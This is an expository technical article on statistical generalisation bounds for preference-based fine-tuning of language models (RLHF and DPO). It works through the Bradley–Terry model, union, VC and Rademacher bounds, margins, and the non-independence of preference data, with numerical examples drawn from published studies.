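# Generalisation bounds for preference-based fine-tuning of language models

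## Preference fine-tuning and what a generalisation bound says

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to produce fluent text from a very large corpus. A person or another model reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Training on these judgements shifts the model toward the kind of answer that wins. The judgements are finite in number, and users will later type requests that no judge saw. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, how much performance on unseen requests and comparisons can differ from performance on the training data.

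### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. A policy $\pi$ is this distribution, so $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ given $x$. Preference training starts from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which usually comes from supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the preferred one. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected response is $y_l$.

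*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example of such data. Its reward data covered 33,000 training prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked 4 to 9 responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Since people disagree, theorists treat the label as a random draw, and most of them assume the Bradley–Terry model for its probabilities. Every response has a scalar score $r(x,y)$, and the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference of the two scores:

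$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring either response, and a score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. The model requires more than a consistent ordering. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time. A population that prefers A to C 72% of the time still ranks the three consistently but violates the model.

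Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. It first fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that gives each prompt and response a score, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the pairs. It then looks for a policy that scores well without leaving the reference policy too far behind:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

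The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalised relative to reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

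This objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, takes the derivation slowly. Fold the penalty into the expectation, change the sign and divide by $\beta$; the task is now to minimise the average of $\log\big[\pi(y\mid x) / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta})\big]$ over responses from $\pi$. The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns the expression into a KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is

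$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose there are only two responses. The common one has a reference probability of 90% and a reward of 0, and the rare one has a reference probability of 10% and a reward of 1. The optimal policy gives the rare response a probability of 23% with $\beta = 1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. An error of 1 in the reward would have moved the policy just as far in the wrong direction.

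Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over all possible texts. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $s_\theta$ as shorthand for $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at a given prompt and response, the loss on one pair is

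$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The quantity $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward. DPO uses it in place of a reward model's score, and needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy during training. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

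### Sample and population

Let $f$ be any rule that scores a preference pair, whether a reward model or a policy with its implicit reward, and let $\ell(f;z)$ be its loss on the pair $z$. Training works with the sample average, and the theory concerns the average over the whole distribution from which the pairs came:

$$\widehat L_n(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f;z_i), \qquad L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f;z).$$

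The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on the sample and the loss on the population. A small gap does not by itself show that a rule predicts well. A rule that answers "50%" to every pair has a loss of 0.693 on both, so its gap is exactly zero.

Excess risk is a more demanding quantity. It is $L(\hat f) - L^*$, where $\hat f$ is the learned predictor and $L^*$ is the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. $L^*$ is above zero whenever labels are noisy, and the same noise limits accuracy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the maximum accuracy as the average, over pairs, of the larger of the two preference probabilities. If two InstructGPT labellers answer independently with the same underlying probabilities, their 73% agreement rate puts this maximum between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if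 all the disagreement comes from pairs on which labellers are evenly split, and 84% if the disagreement is spread evenly across pairs. A reward model with 75% accuracy on such data may therefore be close to the best possible or several points below it.

The generalisation gap matters for excess risk because of a short piece of algebra. Let $f^\circ$ be the best predictor in the class that training searches, and let $\hat f$ have the lowest loss on the sample. Then

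$$L(\hat f) - L(f^\circ) = \big[L(\hat f)-\widehat L_n(\hat f)\big] + \big[\widehat L_n(\hat f) - \widehat L_n(f^\circ)\big] + \big[\widehat L_n(f^\circ) - L(f^\circ)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because no predictor in the class has a lower loss on the sample than $\hat f$. The outer brackets are generalisation gaps. So if no predictor in the class has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, $\hat f$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The difference between the best in the class and $L^*$ depends only on the class, so more data cannot reduce it. Theorists often remove this difference by assuming a realisable setting, in which the class contains the true reward or the best policy.

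For policies, the corresponding quantity is suboptimality, the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. It is meaningful only once the objective is specified. The best policy is $\pi^*$ above under the KL-penalised objective, but under expected reward alone it is a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. A policy can be nearly optimal for one objective and poor for the other.

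### One fixed predictor, and a choice among many

Take a single predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Score each pair 1 if the predictor ranks it wrongly and 0 otherwise; let $\widehat R_n$ be the average on $n$ independent pairs and $R$ the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) derives for losses in any interval $[a,b]$, gives for error rates

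$$R(f) \le \widehat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

With 10,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is 0.012, so a predictor that is wrong on 28% of the sample has a true error of at most 29.2%, at 95% confidence. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the term. The inequality does not depend on the number of parameters in the model.

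It is also the theory behind a held-out test set. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) calls a confidence interval of this kind, computed on data independent of training, a "test bound". Sharper inequalities shrink the term from order $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$ when the measured error is zero, but the measured error is never near zero with labels as noisy as human preferences.

Training breaks the condition that the predictor be fixed in advance. If 1,000 predictors all guess at random on a sample of 100 pairs, each has a true error of 50%, but the luckiest will have a sample error of around 34%. Someone who selects that predictor and applies Hoeffding's inequality with $n=100$ adds 12 percentage points and concludes that its true error is at most 46%. This conclusion is false because the inequality applies to a predictor chosen without looking at the sample, and this one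 was chosen for its low sample error.

The repair for a finite class of $M$ predictors is the union bound. The probability that at least one of $M$ events occurs is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, so allow each predictor a failure probability of $\delta/M$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \le \widehat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

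at once, and therefore so does the selected one. In the example the added term becomes 0.22, and the guarantee for the lucky guesser is a harmless "at most 56%". *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes the $\log M$ as the price of learning which of the $M$ predictors is best. The price is low at first. With 10,000 pairs, a choice among 1,000 predictors costs 0.022 in place of 0.012, and a choice among a million costs 0.029.

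A language model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln M$ is about 78 billion, and with 10,000 pairs the added term is close to 2,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it permits every possible value. It is still true, but it gives no information about whether the model generalises well or badly. To bring the added term down to 0.5 with the same data, the class could contain at most about $2^{7200}$ predictors, which is the number that 450 16-bit parameters can describe. Even then, a model with no training errors would have a guarantee no better than coin-flipping.

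One option is to divide $\delta$ unequally among the predictors. If each predictor $h$ has a weight $P(h)$ fixed before the data arrive, and the weights sum to at most one, the union bound still holds with $\ln(1/P(h))$ in place of $\ln M$. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this method for rewards that a program can check, rather than for preferences, and measures a fine-tuned model's complexity by its compressed size in bits. The complexity term in the bound is then small for a model that compresses to few bits, however many parameters it has.

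### Four targets

Bounds for preference training come with similar-looking formulas on the right-hand side and quite different quantities on the left. Four recur.

A bound can concern accuracy on new pairs, meaning the share of unseen comparisons in which the preferred response has the higher score. *VRM* (2026), a paper on reward models, proves such a bound. For a policy trained by DPO, the score is the implicit reward, so a pair counts as correct when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Wills and colleagues call this contextual preference accuracy. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) instead measure ranking accuracy, which counts a pair as correct when the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. They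 use this measure because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference policy.

Reward-model training and DPO both aim to minimise logistic loss on new pairs. A bound on accuracy does not limit this loss. A predictor that is right on 99% of pairs but assigns a score difference of 50 in the wrong direction to the rest has an average loss of at least 0.5 from those errors alone. A bound on excess logistic risk does limit the shortfall in accuracy, which Wills and colleagues show is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess risk. Because of the square root, the excess risk must be very small to guarantee a small shortfall. An excess risk of 0.02 nats allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points, and guaranteeing at most 5 points requires an excess risk of 0.00125 nats.

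The KL-penalised objective averages over responses that the trained policy generates, whereas both pairwise quantities average over responses collected earlier. A bound on new pairs therefore does not limit the objective without a further assumption about how the two sets of responses overlap. In a small example, with probabilities made large for legibility, the reference policy gives the preferred response 1% and the rejected one 20%, and DPO training lowers these to 0.4% and 2%. Because the preferred response has fallen by a factor of 2.5 and the rejected one by a factor of 10, the pair counts as correct, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its loss drops from 0.693 to 0.626. Yet the policy now produces the preferred response less often, the rejected one is still five times as likely, and almost 19% of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair, which do not appear in the loss. Lambert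 notes that the preferred response's probability can also fall in real training runs.

Zhang and Ranganath argue more generally that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, the rate at which a judge prefers the policy's responses to those of a comparison model. One cause is that old data leave the policy's other outputs unmeasured. They argue that fresh pairs from the current policy would not entirely fix the problem, because the log-likelihood of labels is not an average of preference probabilities, however the pairs are generated.

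The last target is the true reward of generated text. A policy may score well on new prompts according to the learned reward model $r_\phi$ but badly according to the people whose judgements $r_\phi$ imitates. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that when the learned and true objectives are evaluated on the same policy, the KL terms cancel and the objectives differ by the reward model's average error over that policy's own responses. A theorem about finite prompts and finite samples does not bound this error, so a bound on the true reward needs a separate term for it.

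In practice, pairwise loss can improve while the quality of generated text falls. Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters by DPO and used GPT-4 to compare 500 of its responses with a baseline. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling. The experiment covers one small model, one dataset and prompts from the training set, so it does not show how common this divergence is. But it is enough to show that a bound on test loss is not a bound on text quality.

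### What enters a bound

The bound depends on the sample size and assumes independent observations, an assumption that preference data do not fully meet. In the InstructGPT data, pairs from the same prompt were so strongly correlated that shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit after a single pass, so the researchers put all pairs from one prompt into one batch element. A bound can similarly treat each prompt as one observation. Counting 36 pairs per prompt as independent would make the Hoeffding term six times smaller than the number of prompts justifies. Prompts from the same user also resemble one another, which is why the researchers split training and test data by user. Policy training has two sample sizes, the number of prompts $m$ and the number of sampled responses per prompt $K$. Tang and colleagues stress that even a perfect average over responses cannot make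 up for too few prompts.

A finite model class enters the bound as $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of models in the class. For networks with continuous parameters, measures such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity replace $\ln M$. The data distribution hardly matters when the bound applies to new preference pairs from the same source. When it applies to the policy's own output, the reward model's error is multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often certain responses appear in the policy's output than in the data.

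*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) separates two maps, one from the sample to a fitted preference model and one from that model to a policy. The KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ governs only how strongly the policy responds to the fitted model. A large $\beta$ therefore reduces the effect of a bad reward model but does not improve the reward model itself. Closeness to the reference policy also limits what training can gain. In the stylised setting of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), where a policy picks among candidates with random rewards, minimising the paper's inequality over its free parameter gives a gain of at most $\sigma_r\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in nats and $\sigma_r$ is the scale of the rewards. A divergence of 8 nats thus allows a gain of at most $4\sigma_r$, and a further limit depends on the number of preference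 pairs.

A union bound does not depend on the training algorithm, because it covers every predictor in the class, including those that no optimiser would reach. Other bounds depend on how much the algorithm's output changes when one training pair changes. If the change is of order $1/n$, the gap is small whatever the size of the class. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* associates that rate with methods such as loss minimisation under a strongly convex regulariser. It describes the rate as unrealistic for the usual case, a deep preference model trained by stochastic gradient descent, where the best generic rate is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

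## VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of preference comparisons

The union bound becomes vacuous for a large model because it counts every parameter setting separately, even when several settings rank every pair identically. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory instead counts the distinct labellings a class of predictors can give a sample. Rademacher complexity measures how well predictors in the class can correlate with random signs on the observed sample, so it also depends on the size of the scores.

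### From scores to comparisons

Let $\mathcal S$ be a class of score functions $s(x,y)$, such as all the reward models that one architecture can express, or all the implicit rewards. A score function predicts a comparison by the sign of a difference,

$$\Delta_s(x,y_1,y_2) = s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2),$$

and favours $y_1$ when the difference is positive. The capacity that matters is therefore that of $\Delta\mathcal S$, the class of all such differences. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses the same construction for reward models that compare two trajectories. It assumes that the resulting classifiers have a finite VC dimension $d$ and does not compute $d$ from the form of the reward model. The VC bound below is the textbook bound for yes/no predictors, applied to comparisons.

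A class shatters a set of $k$ inputs if, for each of the $2^k$ ways to label them yes or no, some predictor in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Scores that are linear in $d$ features show how this works. Let $s_w(x,y) = w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ might be the last hidden layer of a frozen language model and training adjusts only $w$. Then $\Delta_s = w\cdot\psi$ with $\psi = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. If the difference vectors $\psi$ can point in all $d$ directions, the VC dimension is exactly $d$:

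- It is at least $d$. Choose $d$ pairs with linearly independent difference vectors. The equations $w\cdot\psi_i = \pm1$ then have a solution for every choice of signs.
- It is at most $d$. Any $d+1$ difference vectors satisfy $\sum_i a_i\psi_i = 0$ with at least one $a_i>0$. Ask for "yes" where $a_i>0$ and "no" elsewhere. A weight vector that complied would make $\sum_i a_i\,w\cdot\psi_i$ positive, but the sum is zero.

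An intercept cancels in $\psi$ and adds nothing to the dimension. So does any feature that depends only on the prompt.

The logistic loss depends on the size of the score difference as well as its sign, and the pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be given a threshold so that the class realises every pattern of values above and below the thresholds. For linear score differences it is again $d$. The VC dimension of the comparisons is never larger than the pseudo-dimension of $\Delta\mathcal S$, because setting all thresholds to zero recovers the signs.

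The VC dimension of the comparisons induced by $\mathcal S$ can be far larger than the pseudo-dimension of $\mathcal S$. Take functions $s_k = 10k + g_k$ for $k=1,2,\dots$, where the values of $g_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and are otherwise arbitrary. The score of every response increases with $k$, so a function with larger $k$ exceeds every threshold that one with smaller $k$ exceeds. The class therefore cannot shatter two responses, and its pseudo-dimension is 1. When one of these functions compares two responses, the $10k$ cancels, and the $g_k$ can be chosen to label any number of pairs in every possible way. Bounding the pseudo-dimension of a class of reward models therefore does not bound the VC dimension of its comparisons.

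### The VC bound with realistic numbers

Sauer's lemma states that a class of VC dimension $d$ can give at most $(en/d)^d$ different labellings to $n \ge d$ inputs, a number that grows polynomially in $n$. The proof of the VC bound imagines a second sample of $n$ pairs and uses the error on it in place of the true error. Only $2n$ pairs then matter, and the union bound runs over at most $(2en/d)^d$ labellings instead of all parameter settings. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class satisfies

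$$R(f) \le \widehat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{8\big(d\ln(2en/d) + \ln(4/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

Suppose there are $n = 60{,}000$ preference pairs, about the size of the public dataset UltraFeedback, and $d = 4{,}096$ features, a common hidden-layer width for models of seven or eight billion parameters. Then $d\ln(2en/d)$ is about 17,900, and $\ln(4/\delta)$ is about 4.4 at 95% confidence. The term added to the training error is about 1.5, so the bound is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require either 35 million pairs or, with 60,000 pairs, a model with only six features.

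The bound is large partly because of its constants. Sharper proofs remove the logarithm and leave a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.26 here before multiplying by a constant. No general bound can improve on this order, because for every learning method some distribution of noisy labels produces an excess error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. This is a worst-case limit, and real preferences may be much easier to learn.

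*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, 2019) bounds both dimensions for deep ReLU networks with $P$ parameters and $H$ layers. The upper bound is of order $PH\log P$, and some of these networks have dimensions of order $PH\log(P/H)$. A network that compares two responses runs the scorer twice with the same weights, so the upper bound keeps the same order. The theorem does not cover transformers because attention layers contain exponentials, and the known upper bounds for exponential activations are larger.

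Many practitioners train low-rank adapters instead of the full network. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. At rank 8, an adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has $2\times 8\times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ parameters. Adapters on 64 such matrices have about 4.2 million parameters, compared with 1.07 billion in the matrices themselves.

The bound is still too loose to be useful after this reduction. Even if we leave out the depth factor and assume that the VC dimension equals the parameter count, the class could label all 120,000 pairs of the real and imagined samples in every possible way, so the added term reaches its maximum of 3.3. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 36 billion pairs.

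### Rademacher complexity

Let $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal F$ on a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$ is

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_\epsilon\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i f(z_i)\Big],$$

and $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$ is its average over samples. For a single function it is zero. For predictors with outputs $\pm1$ that can match every sign pattern on the sample, it is 1. Combining this measure with Sauer's lemma already improves the example with 4,096 features, lowering the added term from 1.5 to about 0.71. This is still useless for preferences, since a model that is wrong on 28% of the sample has a guaranteed error of at most 99%.

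Three steps connect the complexity of the scores to the generalisation gap of the logistic loss. Wills and colleagues carry them out for DPO as part of a larger theorem on its excess risk.

The first step, symmetrisation, introduces a second sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ and writes the population loss as the expected loss on it. The expected value of the largest gap between population and sample loss in the class is then at most the expected largest value of $\frac1n\sum_i[\ell(f;z_i')-\ell(f;z_i)]$. Because $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have the same distribution, swapping them doesn't change this expectation, so we can multiply each bracket by a random sign. Splitting the sum into its $z_i'$ and $z_i$ terms then bounds the expectation by twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

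The contraction step bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses by that of the score differences. The slope of $-\log\sigma(u)$ lies between $-1$ and 0, so the loss never changes by more than the score difference does, and applying it to a class cannot raise the class's Rademacher complexity. The label only flips the sign of the score difference, which leaves the complexity unchanged because the random signs in its definition are symmetric.

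The last step passes from differences to scores. The best fit of $s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)$ to random signs is at most the best fit of the first score plus the best fit of the second. If both responses come from the same distribution, the two fits are equal on average, which gives a factor of 2. Altogether,

$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{s\in\mathcal S}\big[L(\Delta_s)-\widehat L_n(\Delta_s)\big] \;\le\; 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\Delta\mathcal S) \;\le\; 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\Delta\mathcal S) \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S).$$

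McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far the largest gap in one sample is likely to exceed its mean over samples. If the loss lies in $[0,M]$, replacing one pair changes the largest gap by at most $M/n$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest gap exceeds its mean by at most $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

The factor of 2 is a worst case. Two answers to the same prompt often have similar features, and the shared part cancels in the difference. Measuring the complexity of $\Delta\mathcal S$ directly is therefore better when the difference vectors are available.

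### Norms and margins

For linear scores with $\|w\|\le\Lambda$ and difference vectors with $\|\psi_i\|\le B$, the complexity takes two lines. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weight vector that best follows the signs points along $\sum_i\epsilon_i\psi_i$. The cross terms in the squared length of that sum average to zero, so

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n(\Delta\mathcal S) = \frac{\Lambda}{n}\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\Big\|\sum_{i}\epsilon_i\psi_i\Big\| \le \frac{\Lambda}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\|\psi_i\|^2} \le \frac{\Lambda B}{\sqrt n}.$$

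The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features, so a reward model with 4,096 features and one with four million have the same bound if $\Lambda$ and $B$ are the same.

To bound accuracy, choose a margin $\gamma>0$ in advance and let $\widehat R_\gamma$ be the share of training pairs in which the preferred response leads by less than $\gamma$. The proof uses a ramp, a loss that equals 1 for a wrong ranking and falls linearly to 0 as the lead grows to $\gamma$. Its slope is at most $1/\gamma$, so contraction gives

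$$R(w) \le \widehat R_\gamma(w) + \frac{2\Lambda B}{\gamma\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 60,000 pairs and $\Lambda B/\gamma = 10$, the margin term is about 0.08 and the confidence term adds 0.005. A ratio of 10 means the required margin is a tenth of the largest score difference the class allows.

The drawback of the improvement over 1.5 is that $\widehat R_\gamma$ counts narrow correct rankings as errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model a close call should get a narrow lead, and with $\gamma=1$ a calibrated model fails the margin on every pair whose favourite is preferred less than 73% of the time. The size of the effect differs greatly between the two extreme readings of InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate. If disagreement is spread evenly across pairs, every pair has an 84% favourite, and a well-calibrated model gives it a lead of 1.7. Then $\widehat R_\gamma$ is about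 16%, and the guaranteed error is at most 25%. If all the disagreement comes from evenly split pairs, they make up 54% of the data. A calibrated model gives these pairs no lead, so $\widehat R_\gamma$ is 54% and the guarantee is a useless 63%. A model that guessed confidently on the split pairs would have an $\widehat R_\gamma$ of 27%, so it would get a better guarantee than the calibrated one.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, let the margin vary between pairs. Annotators judge which of two preferences is stronger, and the score difference of the weaker one becomes the margin that the stronger one must exceed. For linear rewards and margins $m_i$, their bound on the error rate is

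$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\widehat L_{\log}(w) + \frac{2\Lambda B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{m_i^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\widehat L_{\log}$ is the average logistic loss after subtracting the margins. If all margins equal $\gamma$, the middle term is again $2\Lambda B/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. Small margins dominate the sum. With $\Lambda B = 10$ and margins of 1, the term is 0.08 for 60,000 pairs, but it rises to 0.27 if just 60 of them have a margin of 0.01.

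The first term is a more serious obstacle. Labels on which people agree 73% of the time have an average entropy of at least 0.37 nats, and a model that does not fit the noise in its sample cannot have a lower average loss. Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives at least 0.54, so the bound exceeds the 0.5 error rate of random guessing even without the capacity term.

Chittepu and colleagues also use the sum over margins to explain an experiment. They trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on two selections of annotated pairs. One selection gave every preference equal weight. The other, chosen at random, contained more strong preferences and so had a smaller sum. The random selection led to better generated text according to a larger reward model, with a win rate over plain DPO of 62.4%, compared with 57.8% for the equal-weight selection. But on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the equal-weight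 selection reached 80.0% accuracy and the random one 71.1%. The theorem concerns new pairs from the training distribution, and there the order was the reverse of what the capacity terms suggest. Chittepu and colleagues reply that the term matters more when test data differ from training data, but the theorem does not cover that case. An upper bound also cannot rank two methods by itself, because the method with the higher bound may have the lower error.

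Other results define the margin by the strength of the preferences themselves. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a margin condition whose exponent is larger when preferences are clearer, and derives a sharper bound from it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, first bound the mean squared error of the learned score differences, using the empirical Rademacher complexity of the pairwise class. They then use Markov's inequality to limit the share of pairs on which the error exceeds a threshold $k$. The share of correctly ordered pairs is at least the share with a true score difference of $k$ or more, minus a penalty proportional to $1/(k^2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. Halving $k$ includes more near-ties in the second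 share but quadruples the penalty, so no choice of $k$ gives a strong guarantee when many pairs are nearly tied.

### Which observations are independent

Symmetrisation swaps each observation with an independent copy, so it requires the observations to be independent. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but at most four can be chosen without two of them sharing a response. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and Empirical Minimization of U-statistics*, treat this problem for items drawn independently from one pool. They rewrite the average over all pairs as an average of averages over disjoint pairs. The resulting bound treats $k$ items as about $k/2$ independent comparisons, far fewer than the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs they form.

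Responses to the same prompt are independent only conditional on that prompt, so the sample size in a bound for new prompts must be the number of prompts. With InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts and $\Lambda B/\gamma=10$, the margin term is 0.11.

Judgements also cluster by rater. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss on raters who contributed no training data, using a reward model that takes the rater as an input. For logistic regression on embeddings of norm at most 1, the paper attaches one random sign to each rater and obtains a capacity term of $2\Lambda/\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the number of raters. With $\Lambda=10$ and 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the term is 3.2 however many pairs each rater labels. With 60,000 raters who label one pair each, it is 0.08.

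Even for a single fixed predictor, the bound contains the variance of the average loss between raters, divided by the number of raters, $q$. Collecting more pairs per rater reduces only the variance within raters, so for a fixed budget of pairs the bound is smallest with one pair per rater. This limit does not apply to a developer who cares only about new prompts for the same 40 people, so the choice between the two sample sizes depends on whom the model will serve.

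Barreto and colleagues also tested how many comparisons it takes to adapt to a new user. Their simulated users liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adjectives. They trained the reward model to learn shared features from many raters, then froze those features and fitted only each new user's coefficients. Accuracy for new users was 55% after one comparison, 71% after ten and 79% after ninety. The VC term for 13 linear features and 90 pairs is 2.1, so the textbook bound is vacuous even for a small problem on which learning succeeds.

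Machine labelling can increase the number of pairs with little human labelling. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model for simulated robot control on a few human-labelled pairs and uses it to label many generated ones. The confidence term in its bound falls as the total number of pairs grows, but the bound also includes the share of wrong machine labels times the largest possible loss, which does not fall. With 5% wrong labels and a largest loss of 4, this term is 0.2, more than twice the margin term in the example above. The theorem also treats the human-labelled and generated pairs as one sample, although the current policy affects which pairs the generator produces.

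### Long responses and unbounded scores

A language model's log-probability for a response is a sum over tokens, so implicit rewards can grow with length. If a policy raises the log-probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.2, the implicit reward is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$. As the policy's probability for a rejected response approaches zero, its implicit reward falls without limit. The loss then has no upper bound $M$, and McDiarmid's inequality does not apply.

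Theorists usually clip scores to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which bounds the logistic loss by $\log(1+e^{2\tau})$, or about 10 for $\tau = 5$. With 60,000 pairs, the confidence term is then 0.05 nats instead of 0.005. Clipping can also change a prediction. For example, implicit rewards of 6 and 8 both become 5, so the pair is tied. The bound holds for the clipped scores, which differ from the trained policy's scores whenever those fall outside the range. Chittepu and colleagues clip margins during training because unbounded margins made the loss unstable.

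Barreto and colleagues cap the logarithm in the loss and divide by the cap, so that all losses lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by the cap makes gaps look smaller than they are. With a cap of 10 nats, a gap of 0.08 on the rescaled loss is a gap of 0.8 nats, which is more than the loss of 0.693 nats for a model that assigns a probability of 50% to every pair.

Probability ratios enter even more directly when a bound concerns responses from a new policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during policy training without collecting new labels. They weight each old pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce its two responses than the policy that generated them. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no loss exceeds $C$, the excess loss on the current policy's responses,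 relative to the best reward model in the class, is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak R_n(\Delta\mathcal S) + WC\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

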